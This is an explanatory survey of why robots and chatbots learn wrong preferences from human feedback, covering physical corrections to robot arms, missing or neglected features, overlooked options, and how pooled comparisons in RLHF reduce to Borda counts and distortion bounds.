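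Random errors tend to cancel from one push to the next, but a person who always pulls slightly towards themselves teaches the same mistake every time. One-at-a-time learning ignores this mistake as long as it is smaller than the intended change.

Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm, whose motion was described by three features: path length, height above the table and cup angle. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, so only the height weight was wrong. In the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The table compares one-at-a-time with all-at-once learning.

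| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Final cup angle | Better | Better |
| Final height | Worse | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Time and force spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

When both weights were wrong, the differences in the final weights and height were large enough that chance would produce them less than once in 10,000 times. Participants also reported having to undo fewer mistakes with one-at-a-time learning. But it did significantly worse on height in the task that seemed to suit it best, where the person needed to change only one thing. A likely reason is that some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the arm left the height weight unchanged.

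The study gives qualified support to one-at-a-time learning. Participants knew which rule the robot was using and may have adapted their pushes to it. The harder task had more wrong weights but no more features, so the study can't show what happens when a robot has to identify the intended change among many features. Losey and colleagues point out that real tasks will involve more than two or three features.

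### What happens with twenty features

A simple calculation gives an idea. Suppose the intended feature changes by 1, and the push changes every other feature by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Each unintended change then has a 4.55 per cent chance of being larger than 1 in either direction. If the changes are independent, the chance that at least one of n other features beats the intended one is

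1 − 0.9545ⁿ

The table also gives the average error in the weights after one push. This error is the squared difference between the update the arm made and the one the person meant, summed over the features, with a learning rate of 1. An arm that did not update its weights after the push would have an error of 1.

| Other features | Chance of picking the wrong feature | Error, one-at-a-time | Error, all-at-once |
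|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 37% | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 61% | 1.5 | 5.0 |

One-at-a-time learning does better than all-at-once learning in every row, so having more features is no reason to go back to updating everything. But with ten other features, one-at-a-time learning is barely better than ignoring the person, and with twenty it is worse. With only four, all-at-once learning is already no better than ignoring the person.

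Smaller steps would help, because independent errors cancel over many pushes. A feature that went up by accident after one push is as likely to go down after the next. An arm that learned slowly could therefore find the right feature under either rule, if someone were willing to push it often enough.

The assumption of independence is important, and objects on a real table tend to violate it. If the irrelevant objects are all in one heap, their distances change together. Twenty of them behave almost like one feature, and the chance of a wrong pick falls back towards 5 per cent. An irrelevant object next to the one that matters is a worse problem. Suppose an apple lies beside the laptop, and a push that moves the mug away from the laptop by 1 also moves it away from the apple by 0.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The apple then causes a wrong pick 31 per cent of the time, about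 as often as eight independent distractors would together. Repeating the push doesn't help much, because the error is in the same direction each time. All-at-once learning would end up giving the apple nine-tenths as much weight as the laptop.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, found this problem when they gave four learning methods examples of a robot moving away from a laptop with a cup next to it. The cup didn't matter, but all four methods learned to avoid the area where the two objects had been. One of them could separate the objects only when the researchers moved the laptop instead of the robot.

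### Looking beyond a single push

Later work has tried to learn more from the same corrections. People accept some side effects for a moment and repair them with the next push, so these effects are neither noise nor coincidence. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) asked nine people to redirect two robot arms that were carrying a full bag of groceries to the wrong place. Participants could push only one arm at a time, so moving the first arm towards the right place squeezed or stretched the bag, and moving the second restored its shape. A learner that interprets the first push on its own counts it as evidence that the person doesn't mind what happens to the bag.

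Their method judges the pushes as a sequence. For each candidate reward function, it adds up the rewards of the paths after each push, counting recent ones more, and subtracts the person's effort. It then compares the total with the best that someone with those preferences could have achieved with the same number of pushes. There were three candidates, so a guess would be right a third of the time:

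| What the learner used | Correct inferences |
|---|---|
| Each push separately | 31% |
| Only the final path | 53% |
| The whole sequence | 82% |

Interpreting the pushes separately was no better than guessing. The final path wasn't enough either, because the arms were in the right place in some parts and the bag was in the right shape in others. Results varied a lot between people, and choosing among three prepared candidates is much easier than finding weights from scratch. Still, the pushes clearly contained information that was lost when they were interpreted one at a time.

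The timing of a correction may also be informative. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) objects that earlier methods learned from a correction after it had happened and neglected why or when the person chose to intervene. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this idea on 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They assumed that the person judges the robot's behaviour to be getting steadily worse until they intervene, so each moment before the correction should score lower than the one before it. They also assumed, as Losey and colleagues do, that the corrected path is better than the planned one.

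Timing was most useful for predicting when people would intervene. For inferring where the robot should have been going, adding timing gave no significant improvement over the best method that used only the correction. Comparing the two paths moment by moment instead of by their averages helped much more, since averages can hide a brief but important change. The researchers inferred a goal location and didn't use the results to control a robot, so the study is only indirect evidence about long lists of features.

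People can also explain a push in words. *QuickLAP* (2025) tested this in a manipulation task where avoiding an obstacle and reaching a goal were hard to separate. When the robot learned from pushes alone, the average error in the weights was 0.10, and masking some of the features left it at 0.10. The error fell to 0.044 when the robot could use both the push and what the person said. With the words alone it was 0.043, although the language model that interpreted the words also had a description of the push. Even so, the robot identified the motive almost entirely from the words.

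### When the motive is not on the list

So far the intended feature has always been on the learner's list. Suppose instead that the arm has a feature for height above the table but none for the angle of the mug. The person twists the arm to stop the coffee from spilling, and the twist also lowers the arm slightly. Under both of Losey and colleagues' rules, the learner will infer that the person wants the mug lower, because height is the only feature whose weight it can change. The next twist may raise the arm, which would shift that weight back.

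Keeping a probability for every set of weights doesn't solve this, because the probabilities only compare those sets with one another. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) argue that a robot should also check whether any of the sets explains the correction well enough.

Their test is how efficient the push was. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it down. If they push it hard sideways and it happens to drop a little, they probably had something else in mind. The robot therefore finds the smallest push, u\*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push, u:

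β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

This is the same β that measured how reliably people choose well, except that the robot now estimates it from each push instead of assuming a value. Here k is the number of dimensions of a push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints, and λ measures how much people dislike effort. In the following examples, λ is 1. A downward push of strength 2 gives a β of about 9 if a strength of 1.9 would have been enough. A sideways push of strength 5 gives a β of 0.15 if a downward push of strength 1 would have lowered the arm as much.

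The robot converts β into a level of confidence, c, between 0 and 1, that its known features explain the push. To calibrate this, Bobu and colleagues used pushes from people whom they had asked to correct a particular feature, so they knew which pushes the robot should have been able to explain. The new update is

w_new = w_old + α·c·ΔΦ

When c is 1, this is the ordinary all-at-once rule. When c is 0, the robot yields to the push but learns nothing from it. Because people often change several features by accident, the researchers estimate β separately for each feature. The method can then discount an unintended change without assuming that the person meant to change only one feature.

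Twelve people tested it on a real arm. They corrected either the height of the cup or its angle, and the robot had the relevant feature in half of the tasks. When the robot had the feature, the new update and the ordinary one performed about equally well. When it lacked the feature, the new update brought its behaviour significantly closer to what the person wanted, and its weights shifted less. Participants also noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't feel that the robot understood the task better or came closer to completing it the way they wanted.

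One would expect these mixed results from a robot that ignores pushes it can't explain. It doesn't infer a false preference about height, so the person doesn't have to undo one. But it still learns nothing about the angle of the cup, so the person will have to hold the cup upright again on the next trip. The robot may also ignore pushes it should learn from. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people push, so someone who wants the arm lower but pushes it awkwardly may get no response.

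Low confidence could instead prompt the robot to stop and ask, or to add to its list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a method that lets people correct the list in words. When someone says not to spill coffee on their laptop, a language model adds a feature for the laptop, broadens it to cover other electronics, and removes a feature for a bowl that doesn't matter. Adding features alone is not enough. In a simulated grid, a method that could only add them achieved the best possible reward when a feature was missing, but 59 per cent of the possible reward range when an existing feature was too narrow.

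Before a robot can ask about a missing feature, it has to detect that one is missing, and a known feature can make that harder. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the robot arm by hand while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some also happened to keep the cup well away from the laptop, and distance from the laptop was a known feature. From one of those demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. When another demonstration passed close to the laptop, the robot correctly concluded that it couldn't explain the person's behavior.

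A longer list makes this kind of accident more common. Suppose each known feature changes fastest in some random direction in space, and that a push within 30 degrees of that direction, or of its opposite, looks like a sensible way to change the feature. One irrelevant feature will then seem to explain 13 per cent of pushes. The chance that at least one irrelevant feature fits a given push is 51 per cent with five such features, 76 per cent with ten and 94 per cent with twenty. A longer list is less likely to omit the real motive, but an omission is harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues expect that robots with richer lists will need more feedback, and more varied feedback, because a wrong explanation that fits one push is less likely to fit all of them.

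## Third explanation: people attend to only part of a crowded task

Even a robot with the right feature on its list can learn the wrong weight for it if the person wasn't paying attention to that feature. Someone guiding the arm by hand has to keep the mug upright, low, clear of the laptop and away from anyone nearby, all at once. They may manage only some of this and let the distance from the laptop vary between demonstrations. Their demonstrations then look like those of someone who doesn't mind coffee on the keyboard, even though they would be upset if the robot spilled it there.

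The third explanation is that people can control only so much at once, so their feedback covers a smaller share of a task's features as the number of features grows. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues point out that current methods assume people attend to everything relevant, and so treat inconsistent behaviour on a feature as evidence that it has little weight.

People may also fail to show what they want because a movement is physically awkward or because the training scene gives them no chance to, for example when the laptop sits at the edge of the table and no path goes near it. In these cases, as with limited attention, the feature is underspecified, meaning that it matters to the person but the feedback contains little information about it.

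People probably watch most closely what they care about most, which gives the usual assumption some support. Neglecting a feature may be some evidence that it matters less to them, but people also neglect things that are hard to control or have never gone wrong before.

### A separate level of attention for each feature

The standard model of a noisily rational person has a single β. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

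P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + βₙwₙΦₙ(ξ))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β₁, which can't be negative, measures how consistently the person attends to the first feature. If β₁ is zero, the first term vanishes, so each path has the same probability whether w₁ is 5, 0 or −5, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish these weights.

Behaviour depends only on the product of attention and weight. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two paths that are identical except that one is a unit farther from the laptop, and their true weight on that distance is 2. With an attention of 1, they take the farther path 88 per cent of the time. With an attention of 0.1, they take it only 55 per cent of the time, the same rate as a fully attentive person whose weight is 0.2. A learner that assumes full attention will infer a weight of 0.2, and more data will make it more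 confident in that wrong value.

Uneven attention does the most damage. If attention to every feature fell to 0.1, the learner would infer weights a tenth of their true size, but the trade-offs between them would still be right. If attention falls only for the laptop, the robot will risk the laptop to keep the mug slightly lower or steadier.

### Finding what people neglected

Merker and colleagues developed Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, a method for detecting which features people neglect. The robot calculates each feature's variance across the demonstrations, because a feature's value tends to vary less when people control it than when they don't.

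Some features vary more than others whether or not people attend to them, so a feature's variance means little without a comparison. For each possible combination of features, the researchers therefore simulated people who attended to those features and ignored the rest. This gave two distributions of each feature's variance, one for when people attend to it and one for when they don't.

The robot then scores every possible set of neglected features. It multiplies the set's starting probability by the probabilities of the observed variances if that set was neglected, and it picks the set with the highest result. Suppose the variance in laptop distance is six times as likely under neglect as under attention, and the ratios for distance from the person, height and uprightness are a half, a quarter and a tenth. If all sets start out equally probable, the most probable one is the laptop alone,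 at 42 per cent, followed by the laptop and the person together, at 21 per cent. The exact set is uncertain, but the probability that it includes the laptop is 86 per cent.

With k features there are 2ᵏ possible subsets, which is 16 for four features, 256 for eight and over a million for twenty. Distractors also vary widely, because people have no reason to control them, so a robot that went by variance alone might ask how to treat the fork. Merker and colleagues therefore use a language model to judge whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task, and the robot analyses only the features judged necessary.

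The robot still can't tell from a wide variance whether the person neglected a feature or doesn't care about it, so it names the feature and requests more demonstrations that focus on it.

Finally, the robot learns one set of weights from both batches of demonstrations, but assumes that people attended to different features in each. For the original batch, it assumes low attention to the features it asked about and high attention to the rest. For the new batch, it assumes the reverse. Careless distances from the laptop in the original batch then do little to pull the weight on that distance towards zero, and a tilted cup in the new batch does little to change the weight on uprightness.

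### Tests in simulation and with people

The researchers first tested the method on the simulated coffee scene. Each simulated person gave ten demonstrations while completely ignoring one or two of the four features, then up to five more while attending only to the features the robot had asked about. The researchers scored the learned reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test paths it ranked highest.

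When people neglected one feature, the method outperformed robots that asked about random features and came close to a robot that knew which feature the person had neglected. Height was unusual because attending to the other three features happened to give good heights too, so people who ignored it still produced paths that led to a high reward from the start. The method also had an advantage when people neglected two features, but the size of that advantage depended on which two.

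With the apple, bowl, fork and marker added as distractors, the method matched or outperformed the random alternatives in every case. This is a weaker test of crowding than it seems, because the language model removed the distractors before the robot analysed any variances. The simulated people also followed the attention model exactly, which real people may not.

Twelve people then worked with a real robot arm. The researchers told them that all four features mattered and reminded them before each part of the study, so nobody had reason to be indifferent. The robot began with a fixed set of demonstrations that underspecified either the distance from people or the distance from the laptop. It then requested three more demonstrations in one of three ways. The table shows how the added demonstrations changed the reward, on a normalised scale.

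| How the robot asked | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Named the underspecified feature | +0.021 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| First showed the path it would take (a rollout) | −0.016 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative. But the robot reweighted the demonstrations only when it had named a feature, because only then was there reason to assume what people were attending to. When the researchers turned reweighting off, demonstrations given after the feature was named changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as those in the other two conditions. When they turned it on for all three conditions, naming the feature still did slightly better, but the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature therefore seems to have helped mainly by providing a way to interpret the demonstrations. There is much less evidence that it improved the demonstrations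 themselves.

When the robot asked about distance from people, the distance from the laptop varied about three times as much between participants as in the other conditions, and the cup's angle varied nearly twice as much. We would expect this if concentrating on one feature leaves less attention for the others. However, the researchers had also asked participants to focus on just what the robot didn't understand, so participants may have deliberately been less careful about the other features.

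The feature that the robot named also varied more. Merker and colleagues suggest that some people took the request to mean "show me a safe working distance", while others took it to mean "stay as far away as possible". A robot that pooled their demonstrations might conclude from the wide variance that people had neglected this feature, when most of them were concentrating on it.

Showing participants the robot's path had a different drawback, since they often misidentified which feature the robot had got wrong. Even so, five of the twelve preferred seeing the path, five preferred hearing the feature's name, and two preferred no guidance. The participants found all three conditions about equally demanding.

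The study can't show whether people neglect more as features multiply, because it always used four features and the researchers supplied the flawed demonstrations. Merker and colleagues rely on earlier research on mental load for that claim. Their method also treats attention as all or nothing and constant throughout a session, though they acknowledge that it may fluctuate within a single path. They suggest that the robot might resolve the ambiguity more efficiently if people could also answer in words or by comparing options.

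### Partial edits to text

Partial attention affects written feedback too. Someone who receives a draft with five faults may fix two of them and send it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated users. A language model played each user and had a hidden list of preferences, such as writing briefly and in the second person. A "strong user" edited every draft to satisfy the whole list, while a "weak user" wanted the same final text but edited for only a random selection of the preferences each time.

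The researchers trained a second, smaller language model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then had it write 200 new drafts for a strong user. They measured how much that user had to change, relative to the length of the draft. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the edited text, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the edited text over the original.

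| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced the editing that summaries needed by over 40 per cent when the model learned from a strong user's edits, but by almost nothing when it learned from a weak user's. The edited text is used as the training target, as if it were exactly what the user wanted, so the model also learns to reproduce the faults that the user left in.

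The paper's theory predicts this. Let γ be the lowest probability that a user turns a draft into the ideal text. One round of editing leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of the original gap between the model's drafts and ideal ones. That is at most 20 per cent if γ is 0.8, but up to 90 per cent can remain if γ is 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning on the edited texts passes the remaining gap on to the new model. DPO's guarantee doesn't depend on γ, because it requires only that edits improve the drafts.

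With a weak user's edits, DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on both tasks. But when trained on a strong user's summaries, DPO did worse than no training at all. The results for supervised fine-tuning on a weak user's summaries varied considerably between runs, and there were only three runs. Training with both methods together worked much better for summaries, but not for emails.

The simulation makes learning easier because the weak user picks different preferences to act on each time, so every preference affects some of the edits. Someone who always fixed the length and never the tone would provide no evidence about tone, so neither method could learn what tone they wanted.

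### Overlooked options

People may also fail to notice some of their options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a supermarket that sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheap and dull but contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

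In the noisily rational model, the robot has included an option in the denominator that the shopper never considered. Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely kinds of shopper, one who values the flashy pack one unit more than the plain one and one who values it one unit less. With β at 1, a single purchase of the flashy pack raises the probability of the first kind to 73 per cent, and five raise it above 99 per cent. But a shopper who noticed only the flashy pack would have bought it whatever their taste, so none of these purchases is evidence of which kind they are.

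People are more likely to miss the best option when there are more options to look through. A shopper who notices five packs at random has a 50 per cent chance of seeing the best one on a shelf of ten, but a 10 per cent chance on a shelf of fifty.

Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of error a robot can make about which options a person has. A simulated person demonstrated the best path they knew of across a grid with a goal and patches of lava, but the robot assumed they were choosing from a different list of paths. The table shows the robot's average regret, which is how much less true reward it earned than a robot with the right list.

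| Where the best path appears | The robot's mistake about the person's options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Omits some | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Adds some | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Omits some and adds others | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Adds some | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Omits some and adds others | 2.06 |

Negative regret means the error happened to help. When the best path was on both lists, errors made little difference on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same path from either list and the two lists are as likely to be swapped as not.

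The last row is by far the worst. Suppose a person knows of only two paths, both poor, and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list leaves out the rejected path and adds several shorter, safer ones, the person seems to have chosen the worst path available. The robot then infers that they prefer long paths through lava, when they want the opposite. Such large failures were rare. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, but in the worst case it was 24.7.

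A realistic bias could also mislead the robot. In another grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to assume that a goal is meant to be reached. The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It assumed that the person had considered and rejected this path, and its regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a long list when in doubt, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. But in a crowded scene, a long list will contain many things that people never noticed, as with the peanuts.

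### Wants or mistakes?

To correct for neglect, a learner has to recognise it as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't show which actions are mistakes. They describe a person as a pair, consisting of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's skills, biases and lapses. If π is the behaviour, then

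p(R) = π

An observer sees only the person's behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann first show that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. If someone moves a mug close to a laptop, they may want it farther away but be distracted, they may not care, or they may enjoy the risk of a spill. Watching the person in other environments removes some kinds of ambiguity, but it need not remove this one, because there is always a planner that makes a given reward function fit the new behaviour too.

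Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and some absurd pairs are among the simplest. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Describing either pair takes little more than a description of π, and no pair can be much simpler, because every pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce π.

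Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can't even establish whether they want something or want to avoid it. A person who wants to protect the laptop and usually succeeds behaves just like one who wants to soak it and usually fails. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then −p combined with −R produces exactly the same behaviour as p combined with R and takes about as long to describe.

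The attention model has the same ambiguity. Behaviour depends only on the product of attention and weight, so reversing the sign of both leaves behaviour unchanged. Merker and colleagues rule this out by requiring that attention not be negative, which amounts to assuming that people don't work against their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They are about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and observations alone can't establish them.

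One reply is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and they could also construct absurd combinations, such as a law that lists everything that will ever happen. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. They do so partly because human biases are intricate and nobody has found a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour. But the behaviour is intricate too, and a sensible account might turn out to be the shortest way to generate it.

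This reply is strongest when the aim is prediction, since any pair that reproduces the behaviour is good enough. A machine meant to help must also identify which actions were mistakes, which it can fail to do even if it predicts every action. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes between attributing preferences to people to predict their behaviour and doing so to satisfy those preferences. The reply also doesn't rule out the reversed pair, because that pair is about as simple as the sensible one.

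People can judge what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which a machine could in principle have too. A robot that asks about the laptop makes one such assumption, that people will attend to the laptop once it asks and their behaviour will then reflect what they want. This can be wrong, but it is much easier to defend than the assumption that people were attending to everything all along.

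### How accurate does the model of the person need to be?

Skalse and Abate argue that no model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow settings. Reward learning is therefore useful only if it can tolerate some error.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) gave simulated people biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A learner that treated these people as noisily rational sometimes did worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. Knowing the type of a person's bias, but not its strength, often led to much better inferences.

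They also found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, provided the learner models the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they valued speed, so an observer gained less than 1 per cent of the information needed to identify their preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, and the observer gained about half of that information.

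Complete neglect is a less helpful bias. With a correct model of it, the learner would recognize that the demonstrations contain no information about the laptop. The learner would avoid a false conclusion but would still have to find out what the person wants in some other way.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred weights. In the worst case, it doesn't. When actions are continuous, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes but whose inferred weights are badly wrong. But this person has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they prove that

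average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average difference between actual and assumed behaviour

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The constant c must be positive, and it is larger when changing the weights has a sharper effect on how well they explain the person's actions.

To test this on real behaviour, Hong and colleagues collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from how people played. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made the learner's model of the players more like how people really played, its estimate of the location improved, and they found no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large error in the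 estimate.

The result is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer, and the theory assumes the data are enough to identify the right weights. Neglecting a feature also weakens the guarantee. In the attention model, c is at most the square of the attention to a feature times the feature's variance across the available options. If attention falls to a tenth, the limit on the error becomes roughly a hundred times looser, and if it falls to zero, there is no limit. A model that predicts people's behaviour almost perfectly can therefore be badly wrong about the weights of the features they neglected.

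## Fourth explanation: there is no single preference behind the feedback

A person who neglects the laptop still has a preference about it, which a better question might reveal. But when several people gave the feedback, or one person gave it in several situations, there may be no single preference to find.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's answer but isn't in the learner's data. The most obvious example is who answered, since developers usually combine people's answers anonymously. Another is whether people were asked which response is more helpful or which is less harmful, if developers merge the two kinds of judgement. People may also see things that the learner can't, and their lapses are hidden context too, because the learner doesn't know when they happened. Hidden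 context is harder to notice than conflicting instructions from different sources, because it looks like ordinary noise.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college by asking its customers which responses they prefer. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less. Most students benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

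### What a pooled score measures

Most learners that use comparisons rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which is the noisily rational formula for a choice between two options. It gives each option a score û, and predicts that people will choose a over b with probability

σ(û(a) − û(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The learner adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the data as well as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers fit a reward model in this way to people's comparisons of responses, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

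Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda count is its average share of the vote against the other options:

Borda(a) = average over all other options b of p(a, b)

Here p(a, b) is the share of answers that favour a over b, with ties counting as half. (Their own definition also compares each option with itself, which changes the numbers but not the order.)

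The proof is short. At the best fit, no small change to any score can improve the predictions. For option a, this requires

Σ σ(û(a) − û(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

where both sums run over the other options. The fit therefore gets each option's total share of the vote right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Now add ½ to both sides, as if a had also tied with itself. The left side becomes the same rising function of the score for every option, so an option with a higher total must have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to Zermelo, long before anyone applied it to chatbots.

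The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate score for every option. Real reward models have to calculate scores from features, which can make the inferred preferences even less reliable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues in which a weighted sum of features, fitted in the standard way, ranks one option below another even though everybody prefers the first.

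Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that one set of scores can reproduce pooled data exactly only if the odds multiply. If people favour A over B by two to one and B over C by three to one, they must favour A over C by six to one. When the data break this rule, the learner finds the closest set of scores that obeys it, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often.

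### Two groups and three options

Suppose two groups of people value three options as follows, and everyone always chooses the option they value more:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent of people | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 40 per cent of people | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average value | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.2 |

A learner given only comparisons between A and B ranks A first, because 60 per cent of people choose it. But B has a much higher average value, because switching from A to B would lower the value by 0.1 for each person in the majority and raise it by 1 for each person in the minority.

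Now add comparisons with C:

| | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Everyone prefers B to C, while 40 per cent of people like A least. With A's fitted score set to 0, B's is 0.31 and C's is −1.24. These scores predict that 58 per cent of people will choose B over A, but only 40 per cent do.

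Adding C improved the ranking here, but other additions can undo that. With three copies of A that people like exactly as much as the original, A would lead again by 0.54 to 0.52. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same response, so the number of paraphrases in the training data can affect which response scores highest. They also note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat. A would come first under that rule because it beats both B and C.

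### What comparisons leave out

Suppose the majority had valued B at 0.1 instead of 0.9. Every comparison would have come out the same way, but B's average value would have been 0.46, making A the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no learning rule that always gives the same output for the same data can reliably rank options by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

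Noise in people's choices can reveal how strongly they feel, but one answer from each person doesn't show how consistent anyone is. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use a population like this one to show how much this matters. One person in five values option *a* at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value *a* at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With β at 5, the minority chooses *a* 99 per cent of the time. The majority has only a weak preference against *a* and chooses it 38 per cent of the time, so *a* wins almost exactly half of all its comparisons. The remaining options also tie with one another. The pooled answers look like those of people with no preferences, yet *a* is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others only 0.08. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses a similar construction.

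Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as distortion, the highest average value that anyone could have achieved divided by the average value that the method did achieve, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

They also prove that Borda's distortion is at most the square of this number. The table shows both limits when values run from 0 to 1.

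| β | How often people choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The more reliably people choose, the larger the possible loss, because reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people feel.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the lower limit. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. This guarantee is only about the worst case, so Nash learning isn't better in every case. In the three-option example, it would always choose A, because A beats both other options, and would get an average value of 0.6, compared with 0.94 for Borda.

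RLHF can do much worse than the table suggests, because developers also limit how far training can move a chatbot from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with responses a, b and c. Most people want c and get a little value from a, while a tiny minority wants only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, so the scores of a and b depend on how often each beats c. The score for b can be higher because its few supporters almost always choose it over c. This does no harm if the chatbot can learn to produce c. But if the original chatbot almost never produced c, and training can't change that by much, it will learn to produce b instead of a. The distortion then grows exponentially with β.

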